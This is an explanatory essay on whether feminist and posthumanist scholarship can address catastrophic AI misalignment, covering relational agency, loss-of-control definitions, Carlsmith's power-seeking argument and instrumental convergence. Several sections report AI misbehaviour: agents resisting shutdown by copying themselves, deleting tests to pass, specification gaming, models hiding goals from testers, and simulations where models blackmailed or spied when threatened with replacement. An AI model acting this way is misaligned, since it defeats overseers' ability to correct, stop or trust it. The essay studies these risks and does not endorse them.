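# Can feminist and posthumanist scholarship address the risk of catastrophic AI misalignment?

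## What are feminist and posthumanist AI scholarship, and what is catastrophic misalignment?

Feminist and posthumanist scholars study artificial intelligence as a matter of power, asking who owns AI systems, whose labour goes into them, whom they harm, and whom their makers mean by "humans". Researchers on catastrophic AI risk worry that very capable AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will lose the ability to stop them, perhaps for good. Both groups think AI could do great damage, but they disagree about where it would come from, and sometimes about whether the other group is studying anything real.

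Whether feminist and posthumanist scholarship can help with catastrophic misalignment depends partly on how terms are defined. "Posthuman" has two nearly opposite meanings, researchers have not agreed on what "loss of control" covers, and "addressing" a risk can mean several things.

### Feminist AI scholarship

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) describes feminism as a belief in the equality of all genders, organised activity to achieve that equality, and ideas inherited from intersectional feminism. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" for the way race, class and gender combine, so that a Black woman may face a disadvantage that neither her race nor her gender alone would explain. Much feminist work on AI therefore concerns rent, wages or policing, and hardly mentions gender.

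Its working questions are who builds the system, who benefits from it, whom it harms, and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether it works.

Klein and D'Ignazio's analysis of automated tenant screening is a structural critique, meaning that it traces harm to institutions, ownership and social hierarchy rather than only to a faulty device or a bad intention. Companies sell landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent, based on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. These records are of poor quality and come from a housing market with a long history of racial discrimination, so the resulting scores count disproportionately against people of colour. Klein and D'Ignazio also ask why the landlord can learn almost everything about the tenant, while the tenant has no tool for finding out whether the landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Cleaning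 the data would not correct that imbalance, even if it made the scores perfectly accurate, so they propose designing systems that serve tenants.

Klein and D'Ignazio set out seven principles for data science in a 2020 book and later adapted them to AI. Two concern power. Researchers should find out who holds it and contest how it is distributed. They should also distrust either/or categories that hide a ranking, such as the gender binary. They should treat feeling and bodily experience as sources of knowledge, and ask what social conditions produced their data. The last two principles are pluralism, or pooling many people's perspectives, and making labour visible, so that everyone whose work goes into a system gets credit.

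Klein and D'Ignazio now propose two more principles, on environmental impact and on consent. Some of the original seven sound vague without examples. Making labour visible can mean pointing to the workers in Kenya who screened offensive material for ChatGPT. D'Ignazio's own project with activists across the Americas who track feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, illustrates embracing pluralism. Together they built a classifier to find news reports of such killings. The activists refused to automate the work fully because no single definition of feminicide held everywhere and because they also saw the work as a way of honouring the dead. Human rights groups widely adopted the tool.

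The question of whose knowledge counts rests on a theory of knowledge. The feminist philosopher Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge is "situated", meaning that it comes from particular people at a particular time and in a particular social position. Standpoint theory adds that inquiry into power should start from the lives of marginalised people, who can see what others miss. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, a Black woman, used her own face to show how badly facial recognition software performed. Her position led her to the fault, which anyone could then check. It is less clear how the method helps with harms that have not happened to anyone yet.

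Klein and D'Ignazio discuss such harms only briefly, and with some impatience. They contrast the harms AI does now with "future hypothetical harm", in which they include AI robots developing nuclear weapons and questions of moral "alignment". They remark that the people who warn of future harm tend to come from dominant social groups, but this does not show how likely that harm is.

Readers often group the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, with feminist critics of AI. All four work on power and labour in the industry, but not all of them call their work feminist theory. Klein and D'Ignazio do credit Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known study of commercial computer vision with an intersectional feminist perspective. Still, a reader can accept a finding about the wages of data labellers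 without accepting standpoint theory, and vice versa.

### Critical posthumanism and transhumanism

Critical posthumanism is scholarship that questions the idea of "the human" as a separate, sovereign and universal figure. Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that the "post" refers to what comes after human*ism*, the tradition that set a rational, self-governing "Man" apart from animals and machines. Many people misread the prefix as meaning a world after human beings.

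Three writers gave the field much of its vocabulary. Haraway (1991), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, as an "ironic political myth" for socialist feminists. Haraway argued that late twentieth-century science had blurred three boundaries: between human and animal, between organism and machine, and between the physical and the non-physical. Haraway also calls cyborgs the offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and wants readers to hold two pictures of a cyborg world in view at once, one in which a grid of control closes over the whole planet and another in which people no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines.

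In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles asks how engineers came to think of minds as things without bodies. The book begins with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to tell the human from the machine. Once the test used only text, intelligence became a matter of manipulating symbols, and the body no longer mattered. Nearly four decades later, Hans Moravec concluded that a person's consciousness could be downloaded into a computer. Hayles thinks this is a mistake, because thought depends on the particular body that does the thinking. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice* quotes a passage in which Hayles describes a nightmare of posthumans who treat their bodies as fashion accessories, and a dream of posthumans who use information technology without fantasies of unlimited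 power or disembodied immortality.

In *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes the political argument that "human" is not a neutral term, because it marks who has access to privileges and entitlements. The supposedly universal "Man", she argues, is male, white, urban, heterosexual and a full citizen of a recognised state. She also criticises the ranking of human beings above every other species. In this literature, decentering the human means refusing to treat human beings as the only or highest source of value and agency. In *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), Braidotti applies the argument to AI and distrusts general appeals to "the defence of humanity", since "we" are not all human in the same way or to the same extent.

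Many posthumanists also hold a relational account of agency, on which action belongs to networks of people, machines and institutions. In the words of a summary from CSIC, Spain's national research council, "relations come before entities". Mühlhoff (2025) applies this idea to AI by treating AI systems as assemblages, decentralised arrangements of unlike parts. On such a view, "the AI rejected the applicant" is a poor description of an event that also involved a landlord, a software vendor, a records office and the people who labelled the data.

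Transhumanism is a different project, and critical posthumanists oppose it. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* describes a movement to improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. For transhumanists, a "posthuman" is a possible future being whose basic capacities far exceed those of present humans, and it might be an augmented person or a wholly synthetic AI. Hayles, discussing the Turing test, tells readers that they "have already become posthuman", but Humanity+ calls it "a confusion or corruption" of the term to think that people could become posthuman by changing how they see themselves.

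Posthumanism is sometimes confused with transhumanism. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, notes that both movements took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s and that both regard the human as changeable. But transhumanists keep the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress, and Ferrando accepts the name "ultra-humanism" for their position. Ferrando also insists that posthumanists who reject human primacy should not replace it with the primacy of machines. Critical posthumanism is therefore distinct from successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Herbrechter explicitly says that humans bear a special responsibility at a time of crisis and should not argue themselves out of the picture.

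Critics of transhumanism also tend to be wary of research on AI catastrophe because the two overlap. Humanity+ calls the reduction of existential risk "a top priority", and the contributors to its text include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. But the association can mislead. Braidotti describes the "super intelligence" project of Bostrom's former institute at Oxford as an argument for enhancing people through links between brains and computers, whereas Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly a warning about machines that people cannot control. People can fear that outcome without sharing transhumanist goals such as living for ever.

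### Misalignment, loss of control and existential risk

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In a minor case, a programmer tells an AI agent to make software pass its tests, the agent deletes the tests, and the programmer notices and restores them. Misalignment becomes catastrophic only if the system can do enormous damage and nobody corrects it in time.

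That second condition involves loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of the term in laws, policy documents and research papers and found no consensus. Some writers think only a machine more intelligent than humans could cause loss of control, while others require just a "sufficiently capable" one. Some definitions imply that people have no clear way to regain control, but the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not rule out recovery.

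Stix and colleagues' own solution is to sort loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They also separate misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, and think either could cause a loss of control. So a system might escape human control without having any unintended goal, and a misaligned system might cause only minor harm.

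Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two dimensions of loss of control: a thing stops operating by set rules or by human will, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The distinction will matter to structural critics because, while an engineer would naturally study the first, the second depends as much on staffing, ownership, law and who has the authority to shut the system down as on engineering.

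An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. Critical scholars sometimes use similar words more loosely. Braidotti, for example, writes that the centralised business model of digital capitalism poses "existential threats to our collective futures", which need not imply permanent harm.

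Governments take loss of control seriously enough to commission work on it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions and treats human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. This edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all covered the previous year. It leaves such concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. The split has a practical justification, but it means that much of what Klein and D'Ignazio study is now assessed separately from loss of control.

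### Three routes to catastrophe

Researchers worry about at least three ways in which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, and the role of misalignment differs in each.

**AI systems could act against human intent.** A company might put an AI system in charge of its data centres and train it to keep the work running. The system could come to treat any interruption as an obstacle, copy itself to computers the company does not own, and keep running there after engineers order a shutdown. One such program would not necessarily end the world, but a far more capable one that also ran factories or laboratories might. The fear rests partly on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown.

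**Human influence erodes slowly.** A bank lets AI decide on loans because it does so more cheaply and makes fewer errors. Its competitors follow, then employers, newspapers and ministries. After some decades, most people have no work they could withhold in a strike, and officials have little reason to listen to them. Every system may have done what its owner asked. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The better way to tell it apart from the runaway system is to ask whether the machines are acting against anyone's intent. Speed alone is not enough, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control, too, will emerge gradually in most cases. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its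 nature is uncertain.

**A few people seize power through AI.** Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control. For example, a president who lost an election and refused to leave office would in the past have needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, and the plan could fail if enough of them refused. With AI systems to fly the drones and run the offices, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate. The AI systems in this example obey the president perfectly, so better alignment would make it easier to stay in power if alignment means only that a system does what its operator wants.

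The three can overlap. A public that has already lost its economic power would struggle to resist a coup, and a ruler who relied on AI soldiers might lose control of them. But only the runaway system is misaligned in the strict sense. Explaining how the president came to control the drones accounts for a possible catastrophe, but not for why an AI system would resist its own engineers.

### What it means to address a risk

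Addressing a risk means doing one or more of four things: explaining how it arises, judging how likely it is, helping to prevent it, or explaining why it would be bad. People often conflate these, and the example of nuclear war shows why they should be kept separate.

In international relations, the theory of the security dilemma describes two states that each want only to be safe. One builds missiles for its own defence, the other sees a threat and builds more, and both end up in greater danger. The theory explains arms races well, but it doesn't give the probability of war next year. An analyst could estimate that probability by counting past false alarms and near misses, without any theory of why states arm themselves. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could talk quickly in an emergency. The hotline could help prevent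 a war whether or not the people who installed it had a good theory or a good estimate. A moral philosopher can discuss why nuclear war would be bad, including the deaths and the generations who would never be born, without knowing how a missile works.

Haraway wrote about nuclear weapons at some length, and the same test applies there. The manifesto begins to explain the nuclear threat by pointing to militarism and a "manic compulsion to name the Enemy". It also suggests that protest could help prevent nuclear war. Haraway admired the women who protested against cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England, and the Livermore Action Group in California, a coalition of engineers, witches, Christians, Leninists and others who wanted to hold together long enough "to disarm the state". The manifesto doesn't estimate how probable a nuclear war was in 1985, or explain what a radar operator should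 do about a false alarm.

Research on AI catastrophe also has gaps. Stix and colleagues explain how a loss of control might happen and give practical advice on preventing it, such as restricting an AI system's permissions to the minimum its task requires. They think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point, but they decline to estimate the risk or to say how likely any particular scenario is.

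## Does relational theory leave out AI systems that pursue their own goals?

Relational accounts of agency describe action as spread across networks, and they can leave out what an AI system is itself trying to achieve. They don't have to, and some posthumanists have asked their colleagues to deal with the problem. How much the omission matters depends on whether AI systems are likely to acquire dangerous goals that nobody gave them, which philosophers dispute.

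### The misalignment argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave what has become the standard statement of the argument. It consists of six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what power over humans would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
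3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth altogether.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

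Each claim assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Even someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all six at only about 26%.

"Very capable" here means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning means using a model of the world to pursue objectives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers can turn a language model into such a planner. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and adjusts it based on the results. Such agents can substitute for human labour, so developers have a financial incentive to build them.

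The third premise is contentious. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing in a goal directly, and the resulting system may have learned something other than what they intended.

Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want, a problem researchers call reward mis-specification or specification gaming. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race.

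Hadshar also includes a case that feminist critics would recognise. Developers trained a healthcare screening system to predict the cost of patients' care. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. An alignment researcher would say that cost was a bad proxy for need, while a structural critic would ask why less money is spent on Black patients. Either could have found the fault, but only by asking the structural critic's question can we explain why the proxy understated Black patients' needs.

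Even when the reward is correct, a system can also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Most such failures are harmless. Carlsmith worries about systems capable enough to resist correction. Contamination from a nuclear accident does terrible damage without any aim, whereas a strategically aware agent with the wrong goal would try to spread and to stop people from correcting it. It might also have a reason to hide that goal from the people testing it.

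### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The fourth and fifth premises draw on instrumental convergence. A small example shows why agents with very different goals might all avoid shutdown.

An agent has two buttons. The left one shuts it down for good. The right one keeps it running, and it can then bring about any one of three end states: a pile of paperclips, a proof of a theorem, or a garden of watered tomatoes. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we randomly assign a different value to each of the four end states, including shutdown. Each is equally likely to be valued most, so the agent presses the right-hand button in three cases out of four. If that button led to 99 end states, the agent would press it in 99 cases out of 100.

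This agent avoids shutdown because it can get most of the things it might want only if it keeps running, not because it fears death or wants power for its own sake.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, which Thorstad sets out. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could collect from there by acting as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. So power is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from a given state, across the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues showed that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power as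 the second for most ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it tends to have low power.

Thorstad thinks the theorem proves much less than the argument requires. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure to get away with it. An agent that does pursue some power also might not pursue enough to disempower humanity.

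Thorstad also objects to the counting. Engineers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in the example above, the agent will go there in ten cases out of 13, which would solve the engineers' problem. But if a sophisticated agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as no better than one, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. This objection seriously weakens the counting argument, though an agent might still avoid shutdown because it has a particular job to finish.

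### Training does not pick goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's goals are random, to see how much instrumental convergence follows from that assumption. Gallow accepts as fair the objection that training does not produce random goals, since an AI system that people train for a task is more likely to have that task as a goal than any other.

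In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Across larger sets of options and longer sequences, Gallow finds only some bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.) The preference for more choices produces the result in the four-state example, but it is not the same as a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette that leads, if the agent survives, to the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices later, so an agent with random desires will tend to play.

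Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, answer the objection about training more directly. They assume that an agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training narrows the set of possible goals, but it doesn't constrain how those goals apply to situations that never came up.

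A variation on the two buttons shows why this might happen. Suppose each of four end states has a value between 0 and 1, and training has taught the agent to value shutdown at 0.9. Training did not change the values of the other three, so they are still random. The agent accepts shutdown only if all three are below 0.9, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With 30 such end states instead of three, the chance drops to about 4%.

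The argument's weak point is that it again assumes randomness, this time for the untouched states. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds the same assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which treats an agent as roughly equally likely to learn each reward function that fits its training. But a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge may be more likely to have some values than others in situations that are new to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a warning from Turner, whose theorem started much of this work, that trained systems do not optimise reward, so results about ideal reward-maximisers may not apply to them.

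Tarsney seems about right that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but often a poor predictor of behaviour. If one option keeps outcomes A and B open and another keeps C and D open, nobody can say which offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. But power is a better predictor for the agents Carlsmith is worried about, those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that puts every outcome within reach is hard to beat whatever the goal.

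### What models have done in experiments

Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found no public examples of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. Specification gaming was common, with more than 70 examples in one database, but none had been catastrophic.

The evidence has since changed. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) discuss simulations in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave language models conflicting goals or threatened their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies when they could have refused or complied harmlessly. Sornette and colleagues also describe tests in which every option involved some harm or broke some rule. In those tests, models often put their assigned objective ahead of ethical or institutional constraints.

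Some of the models in Anthropic's simulations acknowledged the ethical constraints and then violated them, so a model's ability to explain why blackmail is wrong is weak evidence that it won't blackmail anyone. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion Thorstad draws from a test of GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available. Thorstad asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. Asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave good moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make the crude errors in the older thought experiments.

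The simulations don't establish the whole of Carlsmith's third premise either. In many of them, the experimenters supplied the objective and the model pursued it by means nobody intended, which is different from a system developing a final goal of its own in training. The settings were also artificial, unlike the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the simulations do show that a model can work against the people around it without anyone asking it to, and a theory of AI and agency should allow for that.

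### The charge against relational theory

Some versions of the relational view seem to leave no room for AI systems that pursue their own goals. In *The age of machine autonomy*, Bächle (2023) sets out a version in which there is "no autonomous subject or agent per se" and autonomy is an effect of relations. Lucy Suchman, who has studied human-machine interaction since the 1980s, holds that no machine acts apart from its relations with people. Suchman and Thimm (2024) takes its title from this view, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts…*.

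It is literally true that AI systems depend on people. Even a runaway system would run on chips that people made and electricity that people supplied. But a system can depend on people without doing what any of them wants.

A bank's AI agent might copy its own files to an outside server because a dishonest manager, who plans to sell them, told it to. It might also make the copy without being told, because it had the job of keeping a service running, came across a plan to replace it, and wanted to carry on. The bank, the software vendor, the manager, the server and the workers who labelled the training data are present in both cases, and a full description of the network could look nearly identical. But sacking the manager would stop the copying only in the first case.

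The charge is that if relational theory always assigns agency to the network as a whole, it has no term for what the AI system itself is optimising, the result it keeps steering towards when other parts of the network change. Without that term, the theory cannot be used to distinguish a misused tool from a system acting against everyone's intent. What a system optimises is roughly a fact about its behaviour, which an investigator could check by changing the manager, the instructions and the threat of replacement one at a time. It doesn't require consciousness or a self that exists apart from society.

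A relational theorist could reply that the agent's objective also came from the network, since people chose the rewards and the data. This explains where the objective came from, but people whom the agent could harm still need to know what it is likely to do.

### Suchman's accountable cuts

In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman argues that capacities for action are relational and collective, but that scholars must also trace the differences within a network. One of her cases comes from a study of anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, the work of keeping the body alive passes step by step from the patient to an arrangement of staff, routines and machines, and afterwards it passes back. Saying only that "the network" breathes would be useless, because the anaesthetist has to know at each moment which part of it is doing what.

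Suchman takes the idea of a "cut" from the feminist physicist Karen Barad. A cut is the line that a practice draws between one thing and another, such as a person and a machine. Barad holds that nature does not supply these lines, and that whoever draws them must answer for them because they have real consequences. Barad also asks for an account of the relations between humans and nonhumans that includes their asymmetries.

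This answers much of the charge. The theory allows researchers to make a cut around the bank's AI agent and investigate what it steers towards. If engineers can stop the agent only with its cooperation, that is the kind of asymmetry Barad wants recorded.

Suchman, however, mostly traces hidden human work. Her examples include the nurses whose role in keyhole surgery becomes more central while they stay at the edge of the picture, and the low-paid workers behind a supposedly labour-saving device. She worries that accounts of the technology leave people out and make the machine look more independent than it is. Some critics go further and call talk of AI agency hype. An investigator who learned only from these examples would always look for the worker behind the machine, but in the second version of the bank story no worker gives the order.

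Suchman's account of responsibility has a similar limit. She writes that responsibility comes "neither through control nor abdication" but through continuing practical and critical engagement. This is sensible advice for a hospital, where the equipment behaves the same whether or not someone is watching. But people would learn much less from engaging with a model that could conceal its aims from testers, and they would then want a means of control that works even if they have misunderstood the model.

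### Hayles on cognition without consciousness

Hayles comes closer to giving AI systems something of their own, because she attributes cognition to some of them. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani, she argues that conscious thought is only a small part of human cognition. According to the summary of unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649*, she defines cognition as interpreting information in context, in a way that connects it with meaning. In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) builds this into a single framework that covers bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of AI.

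On Hayles's definition, a system can interpret its situation without being conscious. The bank's agent can therefore register that a message about a new software contract means its own replacement. The argument for misalignment needs only this much at this point, which answers the common objection that a computer program has no inner life and so cannot want anything.

But interpreting is not the same as having an objective. Two chess programs could read a position equally well while one plays to win and the other to lose. Hayles's framework helps describe both as cognitive systems, but the difference that matters to their opponents is what they do with the reading. Hayles also describes people and their tools as shaping each other in a loop, so that we design AI systems while they design us. In a case of misalignment, one side of the loop would start working against the other. The framework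 could accommodate this, but it would need an added account of how training produces the conflict.

### Blackmail as an ordinary social relation

Sornette and colleagues, who are not feminist or posthumanist scholars, do offer an account of how unwanted behaviour arises. They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted social relations into four basic kinds: sharing within a group, deference to authority, even-handed exchange such as taking turns, and trade at a price.

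Language models learn from the written record of all four, including the harmful cases. On this account, blackmail combines the coercion of an authority with the price of a market, and is on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but does not erase the others. A model in a situation with high stakes, unequal power and few ways out may reproduce what people have often done in similar circumstances.

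If this is right, dangerous behaviour does not require alien goals, and prohibition alone will not reliably remove it. Sornette and colleagues recommend more attention to incentives and to where and how people deploy the models, and structural critics would agree.

The explanation still relies on the concept of a goal, which relational theory is supposed to lack. Sornette and colleagues write that models select "locally effective actions", and that blackmail follows a logic of maximising payoff. But an action is effective only relative to a goal, and a payoff must be a payoff to someone. A human blackmailer usually wants money. A model that blackmails an executive to avoid replacement is using a human strategy for an end that nobody in the company chose, and the history of blackmail does not explain where that end came from.

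The boat that went round in circles is a harder case for relational theorists. It was not trained on contracts or treaties, and it did not copy any human relation. It found a way to score points that its designers had not foreseen. Social patterns in the training data may explain much about how language models misbehave, but misalignment can arise without them.

### A posthumanist case for treating AI differently

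Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025), in *Humanism strikes back?*, make a criticism from within posthumanism that overlaps with this charge. They observe that posthumanist scholars appear to have welcomed AI for its potential to unsettle humanist philosophy, since the rational, self-governing human looks less special if a machine can write an essay. They think this enthusiasm was premature.

Cadman and colleagues distinguish "post-dualist self-development" from "technical self-development". "Post-dualist" refers to the posthumanist refusal to divide the world into opposed pairs such as human and machine, or mind and matter. Technical self-development is technical development that humans do not supervise. They argue that this unsupervised development is "ontologically discrete" from other forms of material agency, meaning that it differs from them in kind and not just in strength.

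This is a substantial claim for posthumanists to make, because much of their field's work has gone into showing that agency is everywhere, including in animals, tools, microbes and rivers. A river that changes its course acts on the people who live beside it, and no one supervises it. But if engineers dig a new channel, the river will not work out what they are doing and look for a way round. Cadman and colleagues give posthumanists a reason to treat AI with special caution, which they would lack if AI agency were just one more example alongside the river's.

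They also think that AI could bring humanism back, and warn that posthumanists who do not reckon with technical self-development risk promoting technologies that renew humanist and anthropocentric expansion. They could go further and point out that the runaway system in Carlsmith's argument, a separate and strategic agent that reshapes the world for its own purposes, looks very like the sovereign "Man" that posthumanists have criticised for decades. A posthumanist would be well placed to ask why engineers want to build such a system, and whether less agentic systems would do most of the same tasks.

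Still, technical self-development and misalignment are different ideas, and either can occur without the other. A program that improved its own code unsupervised might still do exactly what its owners wanted, while a model under constant supervision might have learned an unintended goal and behave well only as long as it is supervised. Cadman and colleagues' criterion is the absence of human supervision, while Carlsmith's is the system's objectives. Lack of supervision makes unintended goals more dangerous because people have less chance to notice them, but it doesn't explain how a system acquires them.

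The harms they want to avoid also differ somewhat. Cadman and colleagues are concerned about a revival of humanist and anthropocentric thinking and the distortions that come from treating machines as people, while Carlsmith is concerned about people losing power to machines they can no longer stop. Someone could share either concern without the other. Even so, Cadman and colleagues want their distinction to inform governance and AI research priorities, and hope it will lead to assessments that anticipate risks. The distinction at least gives posthumanists a reason to ask which changes in an AI system happen without human supervision, a question that safety researchers also need to answer.

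### Goals that belong to a network

Relational theorists can reply that studying AI systems only one at a time could miss a misaligned network, which is the same kind of problem as missing a single misaligned system by studying only networks.

In lectures at the University of Lisbon in 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider described what she calls the AI Megasystem Control Problem. Separate AI services, owned by different companies, might organise themselves into a larger system that nobody designed or can see into. Methods for aligning a single model could miss this problem. Suppose one company's agent sets prices, another's buys stock and a third's approves credit, and each behaves as its owner intends. Together they might settle into a pattern that leaves a region short of goods and is hard to correct, because each agent adjusts whenever an engineer changes another.

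Carlsmith discusses a related difficulty in a footnote to the report, conceding that talk of building "agents" more intelligent than humans might mislead if it neglects that the most powerful human actors have always been groups, such as countries and companies. Carlsmith adds that human organisations are still dependent on human abilities and guided by human values in ways that an organisation made up entirely of AI systems would not be.

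The relational approach would be the natural place to start with a network of this kind, since no single component would produce the unwanted result by itself. Investigators could inspect every model separately, find nothing wrong, and leave the problem in place. Even with this approach, they would need to ask what the network as a whole steers towards and whether anybody wants it.

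## Why do some critics reject existential-risk arguments about AI?

Several of the best-known critics of the AI industry, including Gebru, Bender and Hanna, don't accept that AI systems might get out of control, and think that talk of extinction mostly helps AI companies. In contrast, relational theorists who ask what a network of AI systems is steering towards have already accepted that the systems might get out of control.

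Critics give at least six reasons for rejecting existential-risk arguments, and people often conflate them. Most concern the effects of talking about extinction, or the motives and history of the people who talk about it. Only Bender's argument, which is about the nature of the technology, is directly relevant to how likely a catastrophe is. The others could all be correct even if the danger were real.

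### Distraction from present harms

Critics most often complain that warnings about AI's future draw attention and money away from the harm it does now. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommend a Wired interview whose headline quotes Gebru as saying that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*, Branko Marcetic (2026) points to damage in war, health care and education. On this view, the hype also does harm, because people who overestimate AI use it for jobs it can't do reliably and then believe its mistakes.

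In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the complaint as a causal claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI soared after 2022, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may not regard this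 assessment as neutral.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the three studies, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

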